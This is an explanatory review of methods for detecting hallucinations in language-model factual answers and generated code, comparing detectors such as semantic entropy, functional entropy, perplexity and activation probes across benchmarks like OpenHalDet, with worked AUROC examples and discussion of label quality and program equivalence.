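# Detecting hallucinations in factual answers and in generated code: task-specific signals and how well they transfer

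## What counts as a hallucination in an answer and in a program

A large language model writes by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another, and it produces false sentences as fluently as true ones. Researchers call such failures hallucinations. Defined broadly enough to cover both factual answers and code, a hallucination is an output presented as correct that is false, lacks support in the evidence it should rest on, or, if it is a program, does not do what the user asked. A hallucination detector scores how likely an output is to be a hallucination, so that users can check high-scoring outputs by hand or discard them.

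### A false answer and a faulty program

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets, uses the question "Who is the richest person who didn't finish high school?" as a worked example. The model answers Bill Gates, which sounds right because Gates is a famous dropout, but he dropped out of Harvard. The reference answer is Amancio Ortega, the founder of Zara. The model's answer is wrong because of a fact about Gates's schooling, which is true no matter who asks the question.

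*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) modifies a standard exercise that asks for the run of adjacent numbers in a list with the largest sum. The modified version accepts only runs of even length. Suppose a model responds with the textbook solution to the standard exercise. Given the list 4, −1, the program runs without an error and returns 4, from a run of length one, but the right result is 3. The program contradicts no fact about the world and would be correct for the standard exercise. Its behaviour is wrong relative to a specification (what the user asked for), because for some valid input it gives a different output from the one the specification requires.

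Because of this difference, someone checking the answer about Gates has to find evidence elsewhere, while someone checking the program can run it. Both are cases of grounding, which means checking an output against something outside it.

### Truth about the world and faithfulness to a document

In many tasks, the user asks for a summary of an article or an answer drawn only from a given passage, and the output is judged by whether it is faithful to that document. If an article gives the wrong opening year for a bridge, a summary that repeats the year is faithful even though it is false. Silently correcting the year would make the summary true but unfaithful.

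Some definitions of hallucination compare an output with its source material, and others compare it with facts about the world. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), a thesis, gives the usual definition from research on generated text, which is content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source material. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) starts from a textbook by Dan Jurafsky and James Martin, which defines a hallucination as a response unfaithful to "the facts of the world". Zhang and colleagues, cited in *CodeHalu* (Tian, Yan and colleagues, 2024), cover both by dividing hallucinations into conflicts with the user's input, with what the model wrote earlier, and with established knowledge.

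A detector can check whether an output is faithful using only the supplied document and the output, but to check whether it is true, the detector must find other evidence or work without any. Li and colleagues' benchmark includes both kinds of task. TriviaQA and TruthfulQA pose open questions, while RAGTruth tests answers written from retrieved passages and XSum tests one-sentence summaries. In programming, the specification serves as the supplied document, but a sentence or two of it determines the correct output for an unlimited number of inputs.

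### The dispute over code

Programs also contain factual claims of a sort. For example, a line that imports a library presupposes that the library exists. Researchers disagree over whether "hallucination" should cover only false presuppositions of this kind or every program that doesn't do what it was meant to do.

Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) count any program that does not solve the problem in the prompt as a hallucination, because they want to detect incorrect outcomes whatever the root cause. Their detector, *CodeTD*, predicts correctness without running the code. Tian and colleagues use nearly the same definition. They count code that looks right but cannot execute as expected or does not meet the requirements, and they treat errors that halt a program as a subset of hallucinations. Voronkova and colleagues read this definition as excluding syntax errors, but this makes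 little difference, since Tian and colleagues tested 105,958 programs from 16 models and found an average syntax-error rate of 0.0020. *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), a case study from the car industry, reports an even broader taxonomy that includes missing brackets, unfinished code and even poor security or maintainability, and notes that no taxonomy is generally accepted.

Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, define hallucination narrowly, as output that looks plausible but relies on fabricated, non-existent or unsupported elements. By this definition, a model hallucinates when it calls `calculateSquareRoot()` from a library with no such function, but not when it misspells `print("Hello")` as `pritn("Hello")`. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* makes a similar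 distinction and compares a syntax error to a grammatical mistake in ordinary language.

Dasu and colleagues offer the most usable test, which is whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing what it is grounded in. A wrong boundary condition in a quicksort program is an error rather than a hallucination, because the sorting algorithm is real and the repair is small. If a program imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers`, which does not exist, the fault is a hallucination, because the only fix is to remove the import itself.

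The narrow view is harder to apply consistently than these examples suggest. Gao and colleagues class "wrong logic" as a mistake in one place, but elsewhere they class a program that uses bubble sort when the user wanted merge sort as a hallucination. They also treat high confidence as typical of hallucination, but "confident" can mean two things. It can mean that the model adds no caveat, which was true of 66% of the hallucinations Dasu and colleagues collected. It can also mean that the model assigns its own words a high probability, but Voronkova and colleagues report that Jiang and colleagues found lower probabilities for hallucinated tokens in code. Confidence is therefore a poor criterion. The debugger test doesn't rely on it, but still leaves some cases unclear, such as a real function that is wrong for the purpose. Dasu and colleagues call that an error if the function could meet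 the requirement under some interpretation, and a hallucination if the model claims behaviour that the function lacks.

The two definitions classify the same programs differently. The last case below comes from a request for a "Zeta-Gradient BFS", an algorithm that Dasu and colleagues made up. Breadth-first search (BFS) itself is a standard way to visit every point in a network.

| Program | Definition of Voronkova and colleagues | Definition of Dasu and colleagues |
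|---|---|---|
| `pritn` in place of `print` | hallucination | error |
| Quicksort with a wrong boundary | hallucination | error |
| Import of a non-existent module | hallucination | hallucination |
| Ordinary BFS presented as "Zeta-Gradient BFS" | correct, if it passes the tests | hallucination |

The choice of definition determines what a detector has to find. About 78% of the incorrect programs that Voronkova and colleagues examined contained logical errors, meaning the code ran but gave the wrong output. A detector for their definition mostly has to find bad logic, and a tool that looks up package names would miss nearly all of it. A detector for the narrow definition has to find false claims, and tests are poorly suited to this. Among the hallucinations of Dasu and colleagues, 43% were programs that compile and run and are wrong only in what their comments or explanations claim. That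 figure comes from 270 requests designed to be impossible, so it doesn't estimate the rate in everyday programming. Existing bug counts also don't show how many errors are inventions. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) notes that hallucinations overlap with ordinary functional bugs and that only a small proportion of the studies it covers name hallucination as the cause.

### What a detector can read

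Li and colleagues sort detectors by how much access they have to the model. A black-box detector uses only text. It might prompt the model to rate its own confidence between 0 and 1, or sample several answers to the same question and measure how well they agree.

A gray-box detector also uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens in its answer. A common score is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Perplexity is 2 if every token in an answer had probability 0.5, and about 1.1 if every token had probability 0.9. A low perplexity means that the model gave the answer's tokens high probability, but as Gao and colleagues point out, the answer may still be false.

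A white-box detector also reads the model's internals, meaning its activations (the numbers the network computes at each layer) or its attention maps (which record how strongly each token draws on the others). Many white-box detectors are probes, which are small, usually linear classifiers trained to read a property such as correctness from the activations. White-box detectors suit models whose weights anyone can download, since companies that offer a model only through a programming interface generally don't release its activations.

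Whether a detection method needs access to the model's internals is separate from whether it needs outside evidence. Checking an output with a web search or a test run requires only the output's text, so it works on any model, even a closed one.

### Where the labels come from

Evaluating a detector requires a set of outputs already known to be hallucinated or not. For factual questions, the cheapest source of such labels is the gold answer, a reference answer that comes with the dataset. However, checking for an exact match with the gold answer can reject correct answers. If the question is who wrote *Hamlet* and the gold answer is "William Shakespeare", an exact-match check would reject "It was written by Shakespeare". Human annotators easily recognize that this answer is correct, but they are slow and expensive.

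Many researchers use a second language model as a judge. Li and colleagues give GPT-4o-mini the question, the acceptable answers, and any context or known wrong answers the dataset includes. The judge labels each response as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, and the researchers drop the abstentions before scoring the detectors. They use the same judge for programs that answer short Python problems from HumanEval and MBPP, which keeps the labels uniform across tasks. But they concede that a correct response is difficult to label when the references do not cover it, and a programming problem can have many correct solutions that look nothing like the reference.

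Dasu and colleagues compared their judge, Claude Opus 4.6, with human labels on 138 responses, and the two agreed on 130. The judge labelled five sound answers as hallucinations and three hallucinations as refusals. It also often recorded a refusal when a model had spent its whole output limit on reasoning and returned nothing, so the researchers replaced its verdict with a fixed rule in those cases (33 of 6,137). The agreement is good, but the judge received a note with each request explaining why the request was impossible. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a different judge can decide whether a Python function is correct.

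Programs can be labeled by running them on a test suite, a list of inputs with expected outputs, instead of by opinion. Tian and colleagues and Voronkova and colleagues both label programs this way. HumanEval has 164 problems with, on average, fewer than ten tests each, so a program can pass every test for its problem and still fail on some other input. Tests also take effort to write, and Voronkova and colleagues list settings where they are hard to create (user interfaces, distributed systems) or where untrusted code is unsafe to run. A detector that needs no tests would be most useful in those settings.

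### How to read an AUROC

Most detector studies report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated output has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. For example, if a detector gives two hallucinated outputs scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two correct outputs scores of 0.6 and 0.1, it orders three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. The wrong pair is the hallucinated output at 0.4 and the correct one at 0.6. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.0. Many papers multiply the figure by 100.

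AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the four scores were 0.99, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.96, the AUROC would still be 0.75, although every score would look alarming. To act on the scores, a user still needs a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector in the original example catches one hallucination, misses the other and flags a correct output.

The AUROC also does not depend on how common hallucinations are. At some threshold, a detector might catch 80% of hallucinations and flag 20% of correct outputs. If 1% of outputs are hallucinations, only about one in 26 of the outputs it flags is a hallucination.

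The AUROC depends on the labels. Suppose the four outputs are programs, and the one with score 0.6 is a quicksort with a wrong boundary. Under the narrow definition, the quicksort is not a hallucination, and the AUROC is 0.75. Under the broad definition it is one, all the remaining pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC rises to 1.0, although the detector has not changed. Differences in the model, the prompts and the test questions can also shift the AUROC, so Li and colleagues warn that a gap between two published results may have nothing to do with the detectors.

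### Knowing the task

A task-specific detector is trained on one task or uses a signal that only that task offers, such as the result of running the program. A general-purpose detector takes the same form on every task. The cleanest evidence of what a detector gains from knowing its task comes from comparing the two kinds on the same outputs with the same labels. To measure what it loses when the task changes, researchers test it under shift, meaning on a task, benchmark or programming language other than the one it was trained on. Transfer is the share of its accuracy that it keeps. Some detectors clearly cannot transfer to certain tasks. For example, a test runner has nothing to run when the question is about Bill Gates's schooling. Whether a probe transfers has to be tested, because it depends on whether a model's activations mark a false sentence and a broken program in the same way.

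## How the same detectors score on questions and on code

Li and colleagues built OpenHalDet so that researchers could compare detectors on the same outputs with the same labels. Four open models (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, with the last number giving billions of parameters) each answer every input once, and every detector scores those answers. Detectors that compare several answers share five extra samples per input. Of the 17 datasets, eight contain questions and two, HumanEval and MBPP, contain short Python problems. The rest cover summaries, answers from retrieved passages, mathematics, science, tool use and multilingual reading.

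The researchers split each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They multiply AUROC by 100, so random guessing scores 50.

### Rankings on the two tasks

SAPLMA, PRISM and MIND are small neural networks that learn from outputs already labelled correct or hallucinated. SAPLMA reads the model's activations for the question and answer. PRISM reads them with an added prompt meant to make truthfulness easier to pick out. MIND combines the final-layer activations for the last token with their average over the whole answer. (MIND's inventors designed it to work without labels, but Li and colleagues train it on them.)

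Perplexity, self-evaluation and EigenScore need no training. Perplexity is high when the model gave its own tokens low probability. Self-evaluation prompts the model to judge whether its answer is correct and uses the probability that it is incorrect. EigenScore averages the activations within each of the five sampled answers and measures how far apart the averages are.

The table gives their scores on Llama-3.1-8B. Ranks are out of 17, because one of the 16 detectors appears in two versions.

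| Detector | Questions | Rank | Code | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 81.98 | 1 | 67.75 | 7 |
| SAPLMA | 81.03 | 2 | 71.24 | 2 |
| MIND | 77.52 | 4 | 63.95 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 75.99 | 5 | 63.78 | 13 |
| Self-evaluation | 71.55 | 8 | 68.67 | 4 |
| EigenScore | 62.02 | 14 | 72.14 | 1 |

PRISM scores 20 points higher than EigenScore on questions but four points lower on code. SAPLMA ranks second on both, though its score is ten points lower on code than on questions. On Qwen3-8B, SAPLMA's score drops 21 points, from 80.88 on questions to 60.14 on code.

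The best detector on each task also depends on the model:

| Model | Best on questions | Best on code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | MIND, 78.40 | Self-evaluation, 77.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PRISM, 81.98 | EigenScore, 72.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | SAPLMA, 80.88 | Self-evaluation, 64.50 |
| Qwen3-14B | MIND, 78.31 | SEP, 69.38 |

SEP is a linear probe that its inventors trained to predict semantic entropy, a measure of how much sampled answers differ in meaning. Li and colleagues instead train it directly on the correctness labels.

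A network trained on activations scores highest on questions for every model. On code, no detector consistently scores highest, and some margins are tiny. Self-evaluation leads EigenScore by 0.01 on Llama-3.2-3B and semantic entropy by 0.07 on Qwen3-8B.

The trained networks SAPLMA, PRISM and MIND all score lower on code than on questions for all four models, by 3 to 24 points. EigenScore is less consistent, gaining 10 and 13 points on the Llama models and about 4 on Qwen3-8B but losing 6 on Qwen3-14B. So its first place in the table above is poor evidence that it suits code in general.

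The code column is also an average of two datasets on which the detectors often rank differently. On Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA has the highest HumanEval score of any detector, 81.30, but scores only 61.17 on MBPP, where EigenScore reaches 74.70.

A few entries look like errors. HaloScope, another detector that uses activations, has identical scores for the two Llama models on nine of the 17 datasets, including both code datasets, which should not happen with two different models. On Qwen3-8B, LN-Entropy, which is supposed to average the likelihoods of the five samples, matches perplexity to two decimals on many datasets. The likely cause is a fallback in its code. When the samples' likelihoods are missing, LN-Entropy uses those of the single answer, so it ranks the outputs in the same order as perplexity.

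### How much 33 programs can show

A 20% test split of HumanEval's 164 problems contains 33 programs. The HumanEval AUROCs for Llama-3.2-3B are all multiples of 1/230, or fall halfway between two multiples where detector scores tie. This implies ten programs in one class and 23 in the other, which gives 10 × 23 = 230 pairs. If one of the ten moves from the top of the ranking to the bottom, 23 pairs change order and the AUROC changes by ten points.

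Li and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by resampling the original test set 1,000 times with replacement. The intervals below contain the middle 95% of the resulting scores on Llama-3.2-3B.

| Detector | TriviaQA (1,964 answers) | HumanEval (33 programs) |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 82.69 (80.94 to 84.47) | 77.83 (56.08 to 94.36) |
| MIND | 85.99 (84.55 to 87.56) | 67.83 (44.77 to 86.52) |
| Perplexity | 83.10 (81.34 to 84.89) | 52.61 (29.55 to 77.39) |
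| Self-evaluation | 76.17 (74.07 to 78.23) | 86.74 (72.61 to 96.96) |

The TriviaQA test set is large enough to separate MIND from self-evaluation with confidence, but on HumanEval even the 25-point gap between perplexity and SAPLMA could be mostly luck. Because the detectors share a test set, a paired comparison would be somewhat more precise than checking whether their intervals overlap, but the paper doesn't include one. The intervals also leave out variation from retraining the detectors or generating new programs. No intervals were published for MBPP.

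Li and colleagues use the test set itself to decide whether a high or a low value of each detector's score indicates hallucination. None of their AUROCs is below 50, so apparently a detector that ranks outputs backwards is scored as if its ranking were reversed. This makes little difference on thousands of answers, but on 33 programs it substantially raises the expected score of a worthless detector. With ten programs in one class and 23 in the other, the AUROC of random scores has a standard deviation of √(34 / (12 × 230)), or about 11 points. If every result below 50 is replaced by one equally far above 50, random scores average about 59. A detector with no information would therefore be expected to score in the high fifties on HumanEval.

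Small classes can also make rankings unstable when the task stays the same. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) compared four detectors on TriviaQA with two models of about three billion parameters, compressed to run on phones and laptops. The order of the detectors nearly reversed between the models, with a rank correlation of −0.80. But the models answered so few of the 200 questions correctly (12 and 5) that the intervals for the detectors overlap heavily. Two random orderings of four detectors would also have a correlation of −0.80 or lower one time in six. The result doesn't establish that the rankings reverse, but it is a good reason to test a detector on the model one plans to use.

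### The labels for code

Li and colleagues describe their data processing and labelling in two appendices, and neither includes a step that runs the generated code. GPT-4o-mini judges the code by reading it. For MBPP, its prompt can include the test assertions, but it still has to predict whether the code would pass them. The three worked examples in its instructions are all factual questions.

The judge's accuracy on these programs is unknown. In *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark where models fill a gap in existing code, GPT-4o-mini both accepted the right completion and rejected the hallucinated one in 52.3% of 1,951 cases. Claude-4.5-Opus did so in 92.1%, and flipping a coin for each judgment would give 25%. Li and colleagues' judge is instead given whole short functions beside a reference solution, so its error rate could be much lower. Still, reading code is clearly hard for GPT-4o-mini.

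Wrong labels push an AUROC towards 50, the score for guessing. Suppose a detector would score 82 with perfect labels, but 15% of the outputs labelled as hallucinations are correct and 15% of those labelled correct are hallucinations. If the mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores, its lead over guessing is multiplied by 1 − 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.7, falling from 32 points to about 22, and it scores 72. Errors of that size in the code labels alone could explain SAPLMA's ten-point drop on Llama-3.1-8B, but label errors could not easily explain its drop on Qwen3-8B, because about a third of the labels in each class would have to be wrong.

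Bad labels can also distort an evaluation on questions, although it is hard to prove that they have. Mittal and Mittal labelled TruthfulQA answers by their word overlap with multiple-choice options, and all four detectors scored between 46 and 59. On TriviaQA, with a different labelling method, the same detectors scored between 69 and 89. Mittal and Mittal attribute the low TruthfulQA scores to the labels, which gave the models an implausible accuracy of about 60%. But Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge the answers and also found weak results for several such detectors on TruthfulQA. On Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity scored 55.75 and semantic entropy 54.42, compared with 83.10 and 79.14 on TriviaQA. TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions, and a model that has absorbed one may repeat it with high probability every time, so the low scores are probably due in part to the detectors themselves.

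These results also make it harder to compare questions with code. Perplexity's scores on the two question datasets differ by 27 points, but its TruthfulQA score is within two points of its code average of 54.35 on the same model.

### Separate training for each dataset

Li and colleagues train a new copy of each supervised detector on every dataset, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well a detector trained on questions would transfer to code. SAPLMA scores 81.03 on questions after training on labelled questions, and 71.24 on code after training on labelled code. A drop between the two columns means that the method did worse when trained and tested on code.

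The amount of training data also differs. For Llama-3.2-3B, TriviaQA provides nearly 6,000 training answers (three times the 1,964 in its test set), while HumanEval provides 98 training programs. PRISM sets aside a fifth of its training data to choose the best version of its network, which leaves about 78 programs to train on. A network that takes thousands of activations as input can easily fit chance patterns in so few examples. EigenScore, perplexity and self-evaluation don't learn from the training set, so its size can't hurt them.

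A lack of training data could thus plausibly explain why the trained networks lose their lead on code, even if activations contain as much information about a bad program as about a false answer. The evidence is mixed. TruthfulQA supplies only about 460 training answers for Llama-3.2-3B, yet SAPLMA and MIND still score 75 there. With the same small number of training programs for each model, SAPLMA does well on HumanEval for both Llama models but poorly for the Qwen models. Settling the question would require cutting the question datasets down to 98 training examples and measuring how far the scores fall, which the paper does not do.

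### What repeated sampling costs

EigenScore and the other sampling detectors require the model to generate five more answers to every input. Li and colleagues timed the detectors on Llama-3.2-3B with up to 100 examples from each of four datasets: ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science), CoQA (questions in a conversation), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MBPP. Per 100 examples, perplexity took 4.5 seconds on average, self-evaluation 174 and EigenScore 434. Most other sampling detectors took about as long as EigenScore. SAR, which weights the likelihood of each sample by its similarity to the others, also uses five samples but is listed at 5.1 seconds, which presumably excludes the time to generate them.

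Li and colleagues conclude that the extra computation is more worthwhile on reasoning and code than on questions, and the full test results for Llama-3.2-3B support this. The NLI version of SelfCheckGPT, in the table below, checks whether the sampled answers contradict the original answer.

| Dataset | Perplexity | EigenScore | SelfCheckGPT (NLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 73.51 | 51.81 | 66.17 |
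| CoQA | 71.13 | 65.06 | 69.05 |
| GSM8K | 68.47 | 67.84 | 82.58 |
| MBPP | 56.08 | 77.81 | 59.80 |

On both question datasets, perplexity outperforms both sampling detectors with about a hundredth of the computation. On GSM8K and MBPP, one of the sampling detectors far outperforms perplexity, but it is a different one on each dataset. To choose between them, a user would have to know in advance which kind of disagreement between samples matters for the task.

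Self-evaluation and SAPLMA, like perplexity, are alternatives to sampling that need little compute. Averaged over HumanEval and MBPP, self-evaluation scores the same as EigenScore on this model and took less than half the time. On GSM8K, SAPLMA scores 81.44 without any extra answers, but it needs labelled examples for training. The advantage of sampling on code also disappears on Qwen3-14B, where perplexity averages 67.81 and the best sampling detector averages 62.50. Li and colleagues measured compute on only one model, and their conclusion about code may not hold for others.

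### A larger model

Li and colleagues also ran Llama-3.3-70B on seven of the datasets, five with questions and two with code. The averages below cover only those datasets, so the question column is not comparable with the eight-dataset averages for the smaller models.

| Detector | Questions (5 datasets) | Code (2 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| MIND | 82.3 | 73.1 |
| PRISM | 81.7 | 72.6 |
| SAPLMA | 79.8 | 65.5 |
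| SEP | 78.0 | 77.4 |
| Self-evaluation | 74.8 | 71.9 |
| Perplexity | 74.8 | 64.2 |
| EigenScore | 66.5 | 54.7 |

MIND, PRISM and SAPLMA again score lower on code than on questions, by 9 to 14 points. EigenScore, the best detector on code for Llama-3.1-8B, is the worst of all 17 entries here. SEP, a trained probe like the first three, has the best code average and scores about as well on code as on questions. This suggests that activations carry more than a little information about whether a program is correct, though part of SEP's score comes from a HumanEval test set of 33 programs.

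The benchmark includes no frontier model. Stronger models make fewer mistakes on short Python problems, and their remaining mistakes may be harder to detect, so the scores and rankings may not hold for them.

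## Agreement among sampled answers and sampled programs

When a model lacks the information to answer a question, its answers often differ from sample to sample. Sampling detectors rely on this tendency, so they need a way to test whether two outputs agree. They can compare short factual answers by meaning, but they have to compare programs by behaviour, which is much harder to determine from the text.

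### Semantic entropy, step by step

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) try to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib might answer KRAS G12C (correct) on one attempt and KRAS G12D on the next.

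Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, as judged by an NLI model or a general-purpose language model.
3. Compute the entropy H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of the answers in each group.

Suppose a model gives five answers to the earlier question about the richest person who didn't finish high school. Three name Bill Gates in different words, one names Amancio Ortega and one names Richard Branson. Grouping the answers by meaning gives shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, H = 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.2 × 1.61, or about 0.95 nats. If all five answers agreed, H would be 0. If the detector compared exact wordings instead of meanings, it would find five different answers and H would be 1.61, the maximum for five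 samples.

The score is also assigned to the question rather than to each answer, so in this example "Bill Gates" and "Amancio Ortega" both get 0.95, although only the second is correct.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, and it performed about as well as the unweighted version. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without regard to meaning. The models (LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral) are several generations old, so these figures are mostly of historical interest.

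Grouping can fail even on simple facts. A model sometimes gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998. The method put these answers in separate groups because the year doesn't entail the day, and so it flagged a correct answer.

### Five programs and two groupings

Two programs are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every valid input. The exercise from the first section can show what happens when a detector misses a difference. It asks for the largest sum of an even-length run of adjacent numbers, and we assume here that the run can't be empty. A model writes five programs. Three are correct, one ignores the even-length rule, and one wrongly allows an empty run, whose sum is 0.

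| Programs | Output for 4, −1 | Output for −4, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Three correct programs | 3 | −3 |
| One that ignores the even-length rule | 4 | 1 |
| One that allows an empty run | 3 | 0 |

The five programs fall into groups of 3, 1 and 1 when sorted by behaviour, so the entropy is again 0.95. But they all loop over a list and keep track of the best sum so far, and their text is nearly the same. An NLI model, which is trained on pairs of ordinary sentences, may classify them all as entailing one another. They would then form one group with an entropy of 0, and the detector would report complete agreement even though the programs behave in three different ways.

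### Functional entropy

*Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) found that NLI models make this mistake on most problems. The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite on 1,711 problems (1,055 in Python, 386 in Java and 270 in SQL). For each problem, a model wrote one program by always choosing its most likely token, then ten more by random sampling. The detectors had to predict whether the first program was correct. The researchers labelled the Python and Java programs with unit tests and the SQL queries by comparing their results with those of a reference query.

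On more than 80% of the Python and SQL problems, the NLI model put all eleven programs in a single group. Bouchard and colleagues replaced it with a language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, to judge whether two programs would produce the same outputs. The first program starts a group. Each later program joins a group if Gemini judges it equivalent to that group's first program, and otherwise starts a new one. Functional entropy is the entropy of these groups.

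The table gives the range of AUROCs over the five models. Minimum token negentropy needs only one program and its token probabilities. It uses the token at which the model's probability was most spread out over alternatives.

| Detector | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy with NLI groups | 0.50–0.53, with one exception at 0.74 | 0.48–0.56 | 0.47–0.58 |
| Functional entropy | 0.83–0.86 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.67–0.84 |
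| Minimum token negentropy | 0.77–0.80 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.62–0.71 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.75–0.83 | 0.53–0.69 | 0.65–0.82 |

Except with Gemini-2.5-Pro, NLI grouping does little better than guessing in any of the three languages, while functional entropy does well on Python and unevenly on SQL. The number of groups and the share of samples equivalent to the first program are related scores that use the same judge as functional entropy. One of these three scores had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language, including all five models on Python.

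The NLI model detects some differences between programs. When Bouchard and colleagues skipped the grouping and averaged the model's estimated probabilities that each sample doesn't contradict the first program, the AUROC was 0.70 to 0.71 on Python and 0.67 to 0.79 on SQL. The detector loses much of that information when it turns each comparison into a yes or a no.

On Java, functional entropy is clearly better than NLI grouping but barely better than minimum token negentropy. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that Java's boilerplate makes sampled programs more alike. The problems may also be partly responsible. Gemini-2.5-Pro solved 91% of the Python problems, which come from programming contests, but only 53% of the Java problems, which are translations of basic exercises. A model that strong probably fails many basic exercises for reasons other than difficulty, such as vague wording or tests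 that depend on an unstated convention, so its samples could agree with one another and still fail.

### How accurately the judge groups programs

To check the judge, Bouchard and colleagues ran the Python and SQL programs from the strongest and weakest models. They called a group pure if all its members produced the same results, and counted only groups with at least two members.

| Programs written by | Language | Pure groups | Equivalent programs split off |
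|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Python | 96.1% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Python | 96.1% | 17.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | SQL | 96.7% | up to 45.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | SQL | 93.1% | up to 42.4% |

The last column measures false non-equivalence, which is the share of programs with the same behavior on the tests that the judge placed outside the largest group of those programs. All four figures are approximate upper bounds, since programs that match on the tests may differ on other inputs.

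The SQL purity figures are weaker evidence than the Python ones because the researchers compared actual outputs for Python, but for SQL could only check whether the queries in a group all passed or all failed. A group of SQL queries that are wrong in different ways therefore counts as pure.

Bouchard and colleagues describe false non-equivalence as a conservative error, since it makes the model look less certain than it is. But it can still hurt the ranking, because if the judge treats equivalent correct queries as different when they are only written differently, their entropy rises towards that of incorrect ones. This may be one reason the SQL scores vary so much.

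Under its instructions for Python and Java, the judge must also treat minor differences in edge-case handling as equivalent. In the example with five programs, a judge could reasonably group the program that allows an empty run with the three correct ones. This would leave groups of four and one and lower the entropy from 0.95 to 0.50. Since programs often fail tests because of edge cases, this instruction probably hides some real errors.

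### Whether the judge adds knowledge of its own

Gemini-2.5-Flash solves 87% of the Python problems and GPT-4o-mini solves 51%. When Gemini-2.5-Flash compares programs written by GPT-4o-mini, the detector might benefit from Gemini's greater skill at the problems as well as from the disagreement among the samples.

The judge receives two programs without a task description, so it can't check either against the specification. If all eleven programs share a mistake, an accurate judge will put them in one group, even if it could have solved the problem itself. It may be able to infer the task from the code, but it has no way to report that both programs are wrong.

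Bouchard and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini as the judge. When it judged its own programs, functional entropy's score fell from 0.859 to 0.836 on Python and from 0.840 to 0.825 on SQL. The best scores for that model without any equivalence judge were 0.808 and 0.737, so functional entropy kept a little over half of its advantage on Python and most of it on SQL without a stronger model. On SQL queries by Gemini-2.5-Pro, however, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge lowered the score from 0.745 to 0.711, below the 0.726 from comparing code embeddings (lists of numbers that represent each query's text). A judge weaker than the model that wrote the programs may not be able to compare them well enough.

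In the self-evaluation results, each model judges its own program. Gemini-2.5-Flash was not tested on reading the task and judging GPT-4o-mini's program directly. That test would show whether a strong model is better used to compare samples or to look for errors.

### Why no method can settle equivalence

No procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent. For any program P, a program that returns 0 immediately is equivalent to one that runs P and then returns 0 exactly when P finishes. A procedure that could always decide equivalence could therefore decide whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Bouchard and colleagues cite Rice's theorem, which extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

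Some cases can still be settled. If two programs give different outputs on even one input, they are not equivalent. Matching outputs on a thousand inputs don't prove equivalence, unless those are all the possible inputs.

Allamanis and Yin (2025), in *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs*, used a language model to search for such counterexamples. The model is given two programs, generates inputs that might make them differ, and uses the resulting outputs to generate new inputs. Among generated programs that had passed the benchmark's unit tests, the search found a difference from the reference solution in 24%, or about 19% after allowing for mistakes in a filter that removes irrelevant differences.

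The filter is necessary because strict equivalence is often stricter than the task requires. Two functions that test whether a number is prime may differ only on negative numbers, which nobody intended to pass in. Two programs may return the same items in a different order when the order doesn't matter. The television service whose launch date was given as either 1998 or 1 October 1998 raised the same problem for facts. Whether such differences matter depends on what the user wanted.

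### Symbolic execution

*Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025) grouped programs using symbolic execution, which replaces a program's inputs with symbols and works out the condition for taking each path and the result it produces. A program with the line `if age > 60` has one path for ages above 60 and one for the rest. Two programs are equivalent if their results match under every condition. Since loops can create endless paths, Sharma and David explored paths only up to a fixed depth.

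In the worked example, the task is to count the passengers over 60, given strings in which the twelfth and thirteenth characters hold the age. GPT-3.5 wrote three programs that all read the right characters, so they form one group with an entropy of 0. An older model, CodeGen-6B, wrote three programs that each read different wrong characters, so they form three groups.

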